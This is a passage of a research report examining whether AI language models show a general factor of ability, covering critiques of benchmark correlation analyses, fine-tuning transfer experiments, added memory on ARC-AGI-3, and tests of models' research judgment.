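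The figure of 64% can't support this, because it comes from only four models. With so few models, even four unrelated benchmarks would give a first component that explains at least 50% of the variance on average. Chance alone makes the squared correlation between any two of these benchmarks average 1/3. The table of correlations has 16 entries, and the four on the diagonal equal 1, so the squares of all 16 add up to 4 + 12 × 1/3 = 8 on average. The first component's share of the variance is always at least the sum of these squares divided by 16, which averages 50%. Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small for a statistical test and describes the result for this period as only suggestive.

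Even with more models, a narrower range of ability would lower the correlations by itself. Suppose four benchmarks each have a loading of 0.95 on general ability. Any two of them correlate at 0.90, and the first component accounts for 93% of the variance. Now take a group of models whose general ability is only a third as spread out, and leave everything else unchanged:

correlation = (0.90 / 9) / (0.90 / 9 + 0.10) = 0.5

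The variance in general ability has fallen ninefold, while the variance specific to each benchmark is still 0.10. The first component now accounts for about 63% of the total variance. Its share has fallen by almost the same amount as Krakauer's, although the benchmarks depend on general ability exactly as they did before.

His own data suggest that the later models had scores that were closer together. On his general scale from 0 to 100, two models from the second period, Llama 2 70B Chat and GPT-4, scored 0 and 58. Two of the first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, both scored 100.

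A fairer comparison uses five benchmarks and seven models in each of the two middle periods. The first component's share fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer regards this as a real divergence because the models in each period came out within months of one another, so a trend over time could hardly have affected them. But the spread of general ability could still have narrowed between the periods, and halving it would by itself have lowered the share to about 75%. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80%, which left the later models less room to differ before reaching the maximum.

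He attaches most importance to a change in the weights of the first component when one model, DeepSeek V3, was added to the sample. The component turned by 6.4 degrees, which was much larger than most of the other changes but small in absolute terms. The cosine of the angle is 0.994, and it would be 1 if the relative weights were identical.

### Negative correlations after removing the first component

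Krakauer also concludes that, apart from the general factor, improvement on one dimension comes at the expense of another. He removed the first component, which he treats as the general factor, from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24.

But removing the first component produces negative correlations even if there are no tradeoffs. The component's five weights were almost equal (0.44 to 0.46), so it was close to a plain average of the five standardised scores. Subtracting a model's average from each of its scores leaves five remainders that add up to zero, so if one is above zero, the others must be below zero on average.

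The size of the effect follows from the variance of that sum, which must be zero as well. It consists of five variances (v) and 20 covariances (c), since each of the ten pairs counts twice:

5v + 20c = 0, so c / v = −1/4

When the variances are equal, the average correlation between the remainders is therefore −0.25, almost exactly the −0.24 that Krakauer found. This calculation is new to this report. Krakauer's average is no evidence of tradeoffs, because models whose abilities all helped one another would give the same result.

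The differences between pairs are more informative and suggest two clusters of related skills. After the removal, competition mathematics and advanced science still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and coding at 0.53, while school arithmetic and advanced science correlated at −0.80. A model that is better at advanced science than its general level would predict tends to be worse than predicted at school arithmetic, though it could still be better at both than an earlier model.

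Krakauer's other analysis supports this reading. When he removed only the trend over time, all ten correlations stayed positive, and even school arithmetic and advanced science correlated at 0.47.

Zhu's data also give little sign that the general factor is disappearing. The first component accounted for 79% of the variance well after reasoning models had become common, which shows that a strong positive manifold is possible in a population that includes them. This does not prove that the correlations have stayed the same, because the two studies used different benchmarks and different mixtures of old and new models.

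### Size, release date and shared training data

Computation is the most obvious candidate for a common cause. A model with more parameters performs more calculations for each piece of text and usually takes more computation to train. Every study above that looked for a link between size and the general factor found one, and Kearns describes the general factor in earlier studies as largely a stand-in for size.

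Later models are also better at almost everything, which would make scores correlate even if the skills were unrelated. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounts for 47% of the variance in school arithmetic and 72% in advanced science. If the two scores had only release date in common, they would still correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58.

Researchers can remove size or date statistically and see what remains:

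| Study | Removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Model size | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Release date | Average correlation | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Krakauer | Release date | Share of first component | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | Share of first factor | 74.5% | 59.6% |

In each case the general factor weakens but remains. Among models of the same size, or from the same month, those that do well on one benchmark still tend to do well on many others. The weakening is harder to interpret. Release date stands in for more computation, better data and better training methods, so adjusting for it also removes real progress, as Zhu points out. Zhu found that training computation added little once date was accounted for, but computation figures exist for only some of the models.

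Differences in the amount or quality of training data could also contribute to the correlations, but only if the same data helps with several tasks. Text that every model has seen cannot explain why some models are better than others. A model trained on more scientific papers, however, might do better at chemistry, statistics and reading long documents. This is close to Thomson's sampling explanation, with pieces of knowledge in place of his bonds.

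Mutualism could also explain the correlations, since a skill that a model learns early in training might help it learn others. Scores from finished models cannot show whether this happened, because they do not record the order in which the skills developed.

### Whether machines need a shared architecture to show g

If people show a g factor because they share an architecture, very different AI systems need not show one. A language model could do very well on a written test about football but be unable to play, while a trained monkey might play well but fail the test. It makes little sense to ask whether a language model or a self-driving car is more intelligent.

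The reply that computation could serve as g in AI systems is based on a comparison with neurons. The human brain uses similar neurons for very different tasks, so small differences in neurons between people could affect every ability. Similarly, more computation or more efficient software could improve everything an AI system does.

These two positions conflict less than they seem to. A shared architecture cannot produce correlations by itself, because it does not make people differ, but it can make one difference, such as faster neurons, affect many abilities. The same should be true of AI models with similar designs. Nearly all the models in the studies above are language models, so both sides would expect their scores to be strongly correlated. Adding chess programs and self-driving cars to the sample would weaken the correlations without changing any of the language models.

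There is some evidence that a missing or weak part matters even among language models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) confirmed a general factor across 156 models and 10 standard benchmarks. They then gave ten models that can process images tests adapted from neuropsychology. In one, the model searches for tokens hidden in boxes and must avoid boxes it has already ruled out. When the boxes appeared only as images, the models' scores ranged from 0 to 1, the full scale. Adding a written description with no new information raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, so GPT-5 could evidently do the reasoning but had trouble with the images.

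Scores on the new tests correlated positively with scores on the standard benchmarks, but the new tests also measured abilities that those benchmarks miss. A general factor from text-based benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to abilities that depend on other parts of a system. For a mind far beyond human level, more computation would probably improve what its parts can already do but would not necessarily supply a missing part.

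### Deep and contingent worlds

The correlations might also arise because developers work on many abilities at once, since customers want models that can write, program and do mathematics. Epoch AI contrasts two worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can improve performance only by raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers work on all of them.

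The deep world corresponds to the common-cause explanation. In the contingent world, scores correlate because some developers have more money, data and skill than others and use them to improve many abilities. This has no real counterpart among the explanations of human correlations, because no one designs people to do well on every test.

The history of AI has examples of both narrow and broad ability. AlphaGo became superhuman at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Early language models were trained only to predict ordinary web text, yet they outperformed specialised programs on many language tasks.

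Epoch AI treats the second component in its data as evidence for the contingent world, but admits that the evidence is weak because the component was small and barely significant. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and work as an agent, and the Claude models of the time were excellent at these but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. If a single ability governed everything, concentrating on coding should have improved their mathematics too. A common cause plus some specific abilities would also produce such a component. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy it if general improvement were enough. But they might also buy it because training on specialised tasks improves other abilities.

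A benchmark unlike anything the models trained on could help to separate the two worlds, because scores on it should still follow the general factor in the deep world but not in the contingent one. Epoch AI sees two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual for a model. And benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract the most attention, which could make exceptions to the general factor seem more common than they are.

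The forecast for a mind far beyond human level differs between the two worlds. Suppose such a mind needs 40 abilities. In the deep world, a developer who pays to raise one also raises the other 39. In the contingent world, the developer has to pay for each one separately, so raising them all costs about 40 times as much as raising one. Epoch AI expects that capabilities could still improve quite generally in the contingent world, but only as long as investment keeps growing. Abilities that nobody paid to improve, or that lacked suitable training data, would fall behind.

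## Changing one thing in an AI system and watching the other abilities

Benchmark scores could be correlated because one underlying ability raises all the others or because developers improve each ability separately. The correlation alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but an experiment can provide better evidence. A researcher copies a model, changes one thing in the copy and gives both versions the same tests. Any difference in the scores then comes from the change or from chance. Nobody can copy a person this way, but a model is a file of numbers that anyone with access can duplicate.

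Each of the three changes to a mind has a rough counterpart in AI:

(a) More computation or more varied training data may raise everything in which models differ.

(b) Further training on one skill, such as mathematics, raises what serves that skill.

(c) A new tool, memory or sense changes the structure.

The explanations differ most on change (b). The common-cause explanation predicts that a gain in one ability will leave the others unchanged, sampling predicts that it will raise them substantially, and mutualism predicts that it will raise them slightly. In their standard forms, none of the three predicts that the other abilities will fall.

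### Training a model only on mathematics

Most of these experiments start with a base model, which has learned to predict text, and train it further in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions, usually written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and training makes it more likely to produce the ones that reach the right answer.

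Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared reinforcement learning with imitation on Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems alone, the model improved on all eight tests outside mathematics. Imitation raised its mathematics scores almost as much, but its score for following instructions fell from 69% to 42%.

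Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning on the same base model, with problems from the same collection, and also on Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Their results were more mixed. Of 14 tests outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. The table gives some of the scores before and after training, in percent:

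| Test | Qwen, 2025 study | Qwen, 2026 study | Gemma, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

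Some of the apparent transfer depends on how the researchers ran the tests. The same base model scored 10.7% on planning in one study and 54.3% in the other, so training on mathematics seemed to add 55 points in the first and 12 in the second. Huan and colleagues calculate that the model's relative gains on other reasoning tests were about 80% as large as its relative gains in mathematics. Without the planning test, their scores give a ratio of about 15%. A base model often fails to answer in the format a test requires, and training on almost any subject may correct this.

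Apparent losses of ability can mislead in the same way. On the HaluEval test, a model must answer yes or no to whether a statement is made up, so guessing would earn about half the marks. Both models that Cheng and colleagues trained by imitation scored exactly zero. They had probably stopped giving answers that the scoring program could read, rather than lost the ability.

The 2025 results look like a rise in a common cause, since everything improved. But if mathematics problems raised a general ability, they should have done so in Gemma too. Gemma's mathematics scores rose by only a few points, which could explain small gains in other abilities, but not why ten other scores fell.

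### Which gains spread, and in which direction

*When Domains Interact* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Whichever subject the model was trained on, its score on a standard mathematics test rose by about 20 percentage points. But its logic and puzzle scores hardly changed unless it was trained on those subjects, and the pattern for science was somewhere in between.

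This asymmetry is a problem for the sampling explanation. If two tasks share 250 elements, strengthening every element of either task by 1 point should raise the other by 250 points. The asymmetry is also a problem for the common-cause explanation, because a common cause should have raised logic and puzzles along with mathematics. Mutualism can accommodate it, because puzzles could help mathematics more than mathematics helps puzzles.

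A simpler explanation, though, is that almost any further practice can bring out what a model already knows. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found a similar divide. Mathematics, code and science gained from training on other subjects, while logic, simulation and questions about tables mostly needed training of their own. The paper points out that models read far more about the first group during their original training. Scores on harder mathematics and coding tests improved much less from training on other subjects. This kind of transfer should therefore shrink once training has brought out most of what the model knows, and it is weak evidence about abilities the model still has to build.

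Other results look more like the effect of overlapping elements. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found that gains in mathematics and code, which both have strict rules, carried over to each other, but it found little evidence that they extended to less structured subjects. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), practice at long office tasks improved a model's programming, perhaps because both require it to keep track of a goal and check results. The study used only one model and one training run, and it did not compare office work with the same amount of programming practice.

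Training one ability sometimes doesn't improve others. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) fine-tuned models on either mathematics or code, and in every case they failed at the other. The common-cause model predicts this result when only the part specific to one ability improves. However, some of these models had not been pretrained on ordinary text, so they had much less shared knowledge for the new skill to build on.

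Positive transfer can also come from the teacher. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model guides each step. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that distillation on code or science questions generally improved mathematics, but the choice of teacher mattered more than the subject of the questions. A teacher that is good at mathematics may pass on some of that skill while it corrects code, in which case the experiment did not train only one ability.

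The result closest to mutualism comes from mixed training. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to the 48,000 mathematics problems used to train Qwen, the model scored 46.2% on AIME 2024 instead of 33.1%. The number of training steps stayed the same, so it improved more at mathematics with slightly less mathematics training. Its score in coding contests also rose, from 23.6% to 30.2%. But the model in the 2025 study scored 55.7% on AIME 2024 after training on mathematics alone, which suggests that other details of training can matter as much as the added code.

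### How one skill can displace another

Cheng and colleagues think these gains and losses come from changes in the strategies a model chooses. They compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after training. With up to 16 attempts at each question, the average number of different strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

Their theory divides an answer into two stages: the model picks a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning favours strategies that worked on the training problems and keeps their relative odds. In the extreme case, the model gives up all the others, and on a new task

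chance of a suitable strategy = chance of picking one that is both favoured and suitable / chance of picking a favoured one

Suppose that before training, a model uses algebra 40% of the time, estimation 30%, exhaustive search 20% and analogy 10%, and that training on mathematics leaves only algebra and estimation, in the same ratio. If a new task requires algebra, the chance that the model uses a suitable strategy rises from 0.4 to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. If the task requires exhaustive search, the chance falls from 0.2 to zero.

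Strategies that serve many tasks resemble the elements in Thomson's model, except that strengthening a strategy can harm some tasks, while strengthening an element never does. The chances of picking each strategy must add up to 1, so a system that becomes more likely to pick one becomes less likely to pick the others. Mutualism would represent the resulting tradeoffs as negative couplings. A better way of matching strategies to tasks would remove these tradeoffs.

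The narrowing may also reduce what a model can do with many attempts. After mathematics training, Qwen solved 33% of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt, up from 16%. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, it solved 83%, down from 90%. The drop is only two problems out of 30, and on a planning task called BoxNet, the trained model did better even with 1,024 attempts (51% against 34%).

Some of the losses are reversible. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), models trained by imitation first got better at reasoning outside the training subject and then got worse, and reinforcement learning later restored most of what they had lost. In *LMM-R1* (2025), imitating written reasoning made a model with 3 billion parameters that handles both images and text much worse at other tasks, but after reinforcement learning on geometry its overall performance rose above its starting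 level.

Forgetting has no close parallel in human development. A child who spends a month on chess still talks, reads and plays every day, but a model that trains only on mathematics gets no practice at anything else, and the training alters parameters that its other abilities also use. Fine-tuning also begins after a model has acquired most of its abilities, whereas mutualism describes abilities that grow together over years. A closer test of mutualism would be to train models from the start with and without one subject, then compare how fast their other abilities grow.

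### More computation for the same training

Lengthening a training run is a partial version of change (a). Cheng and colleagues extended their runs from 200 to 350 steps, which nearly doubled the computation. They had fitted two curves to the first 200 steps, one that approaches a ceiling and one that rises by the same amount each time computation doubles. For AIME 2024 in the mathematics-only run, each curve explained 98% of the variation, but the first had a ceiling of 36% and the second had no limit below the maximum score.

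During the extra training steps, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while the run that included code began to level off. Both curves predicted mathematics scores more accurately than they predicted coding and planning scores. So even when researchers control the training and measure the results directly, the early part of a curve gives little evidence of whether growth has a limit.

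Putting more computation into training on one subject also does not make the gains spread to others. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), models of various sizes improved steadily at mathematics as they received more training on it. They improved only slightly at coding and science, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. The study scaled up training on only one skill, so it does not show what more computation and more varied data would do together.

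### Adding a memory

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games with unexplained rules, provides a clear case of change (c). According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. When the software preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next, it scored 99.9%, and the run cost $19,000 instead of $26,000.

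The result resembles the multiplication rule in process overlap theory. If the model's reasoning was good enough for nearly every game, a memory term of about 0.63 would explain the lower score, and no improvement in reasoning could have raised it further. But the resemblance is loose, because the comparison covers only one benchmark. A better memory would probably help most with long tasks and little with questions the model can answer in one step, so adding one could make a mind's abilities diverge even if it harmed none of them.

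### Abilities that have passed human level

Mathematics is among the strongest abilities of current models. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch announcement for that model, that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of an advanced mathematics benchmark, and had already helped to solve long-open problems. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, describe AI as quickly solving one very hard open problem in mathematics after another.

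Models seem much worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which one experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Almost all the models scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at long practical tasks.

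The evidence for this lag is weaker than the gap suggests. With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing. The researchers' own preferences were unstable, with an estimated agreement of only 53% before discussion. The 77% figure applies to the pairs that remained after discussion and the removal of close or uncertain judgments. A commenter on the *TASTE* post estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The test also cannot detect judgment better than the researchers' own, because a model loses marks whenever it disagrees with them.

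*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured a related skill by its results. In eight AI research tasks, a model designed experiments and interpreted the outcomes, while a separate coding agent ran them. Compared with the best attempt at each task by 24 recruited experts, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that it needed less than half as much computing time to reach the same score. GPT-4, from 2023, was 0.03 times as efficient. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

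Feedback may be one reason the results differ. The *TasteVal* tasks give a clear score after each experiment, whereas nobody learns within minutes whether a research proposal was a good idea. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule from Claude Opus 5.0, and its efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts had been able to see their scores.

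The tests also cover different parts of research. *TasteVal* supplies the problem, but judging proposals requires deciding which problems matter and which plans will work. Hall and Myers found a similar split in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by six models with the papers that researchers published the following year. The proposals covered similar topics and methods but rarely included the same concrete approaches, and expert reviewers marked the proposals down most for their expected chance of success.

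Models' ability to invent may also lag. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. In *TasteVal*, none of the 540 model submissions examined contained an invented component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. Models can therefore surpass experts at some research without inventing anything, at least on tasks that take a few days.

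### Four scores instead of one

A 2026 extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index gives each AI model four abilities instead of one and places nine groups of people on the same scales. It predicts the score on a benchmark as

expected score = guessing level + (1 − guessing level) × f(weighted abilities − difficulty)

Here f is the same S-shaped function as in process overlap theory. On a test with four options, guessing earns 0.25, so a model whose weighted abilities exactly match the difficulty should score 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.625. The four abilities take their names from the benchmarks that depend on them most:

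| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science, advanced mathematics | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long practical tasks | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests of general knowledge and reading | Unknown, because nobody had tested them |

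Every model since 2023 scores above the human groups on the science scale, mainly because the tests reward knowledge of many fields. A skilled generalist scores 22% on one of these tests, slightly worse than guessing, so outscoring people on it does not make a model a better scientist.

Forecasts from the same data predict that models will pass a committee of experts at agentic tasks by mid-2027 and the best individuals in fluid intelligence by mid-2028. These dates could easily change, because only 6% of the possible scores exist and four of the ten runs of the analysis placed the human groups differently. The estimates also predate GPT-6 Astra, which used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the ARC-AGI-3 levels when its reasoning was preserved.

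Four abilities predicted missing scores much better than one did, which is evidence against a single general capability. But the extension cannot show whether all abilities rise together, because it assumes that each new release in a family tends to improve on the last and that no ability ever lowers a benchmark score.

In the main version, a strong ability can make up for a weak one. Another version multiplied the abilities, as process overlap theory does, but its calculations never converged. An intermediate version converged only under heavy restrictions and predicted scores less well than the main version. This is slight evidence against the multiplication rule for AI models, although the failure could also come from having so few scores.

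### Separating a lag from a tradeoff

A model's weaker ability can move closer to human level while falling further behind its stronger one. Suppose a model's mathematical ability rises from 2 standard deviations below the human average to 6 above, while its judgment of research rises from 3 below to 1 below. Its judgment is now closer to the human average, but the gap between the two abilities has grown from 1 standard deviation to 7, even though both improved.

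Some gaps between models and people have closed very quickly. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1%, according to R&D World, and within the same year GPT-6 Astra reached nearly 100%. Models have also gone from running experiments far less efficiently than experts to running them more efficiently. Almost all models still judge proposals at close to chance, and the test is too small to reveal a slow improvement. Data on choosing questions and inventing methods are too sparse to establish a trend. Models have improved so much at mathematics that the gaps among their own abilities have probably widened.

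A lag becomes a tradeoff only if improving one ability lowers another. Mathematics training cut Qwen's score for using tools from 30.9% to 22.7%, but training on the same problems raised Gemma's from 43.3% to 52.6%, so mathematics training does not always weaken tool use. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* also found that training on a mixture of subjects worked at least as well as training on one. That would be unlikely if improving in one subject usually made a model worse at the others.

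GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, is a harder case. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as solving extremely hard problems but often misreading what its users want, which earlier models no longer seemed to do. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked it first on a benchmark covering 11 professional fields but found it weak at software engineering.

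If the model is worse at understanding users than its predecessors, one ability has fallen while others rose. The rise didn't necessarily cause the fall, since OpenAI may have paid less attention to this skill during training. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said OpenAI had more work to do on making its models pleasant to work with and would prioritize this. Researchers could test for a causal link directly by training the same model further on understanding users' requests, then checking whether it got worse at hard problems.
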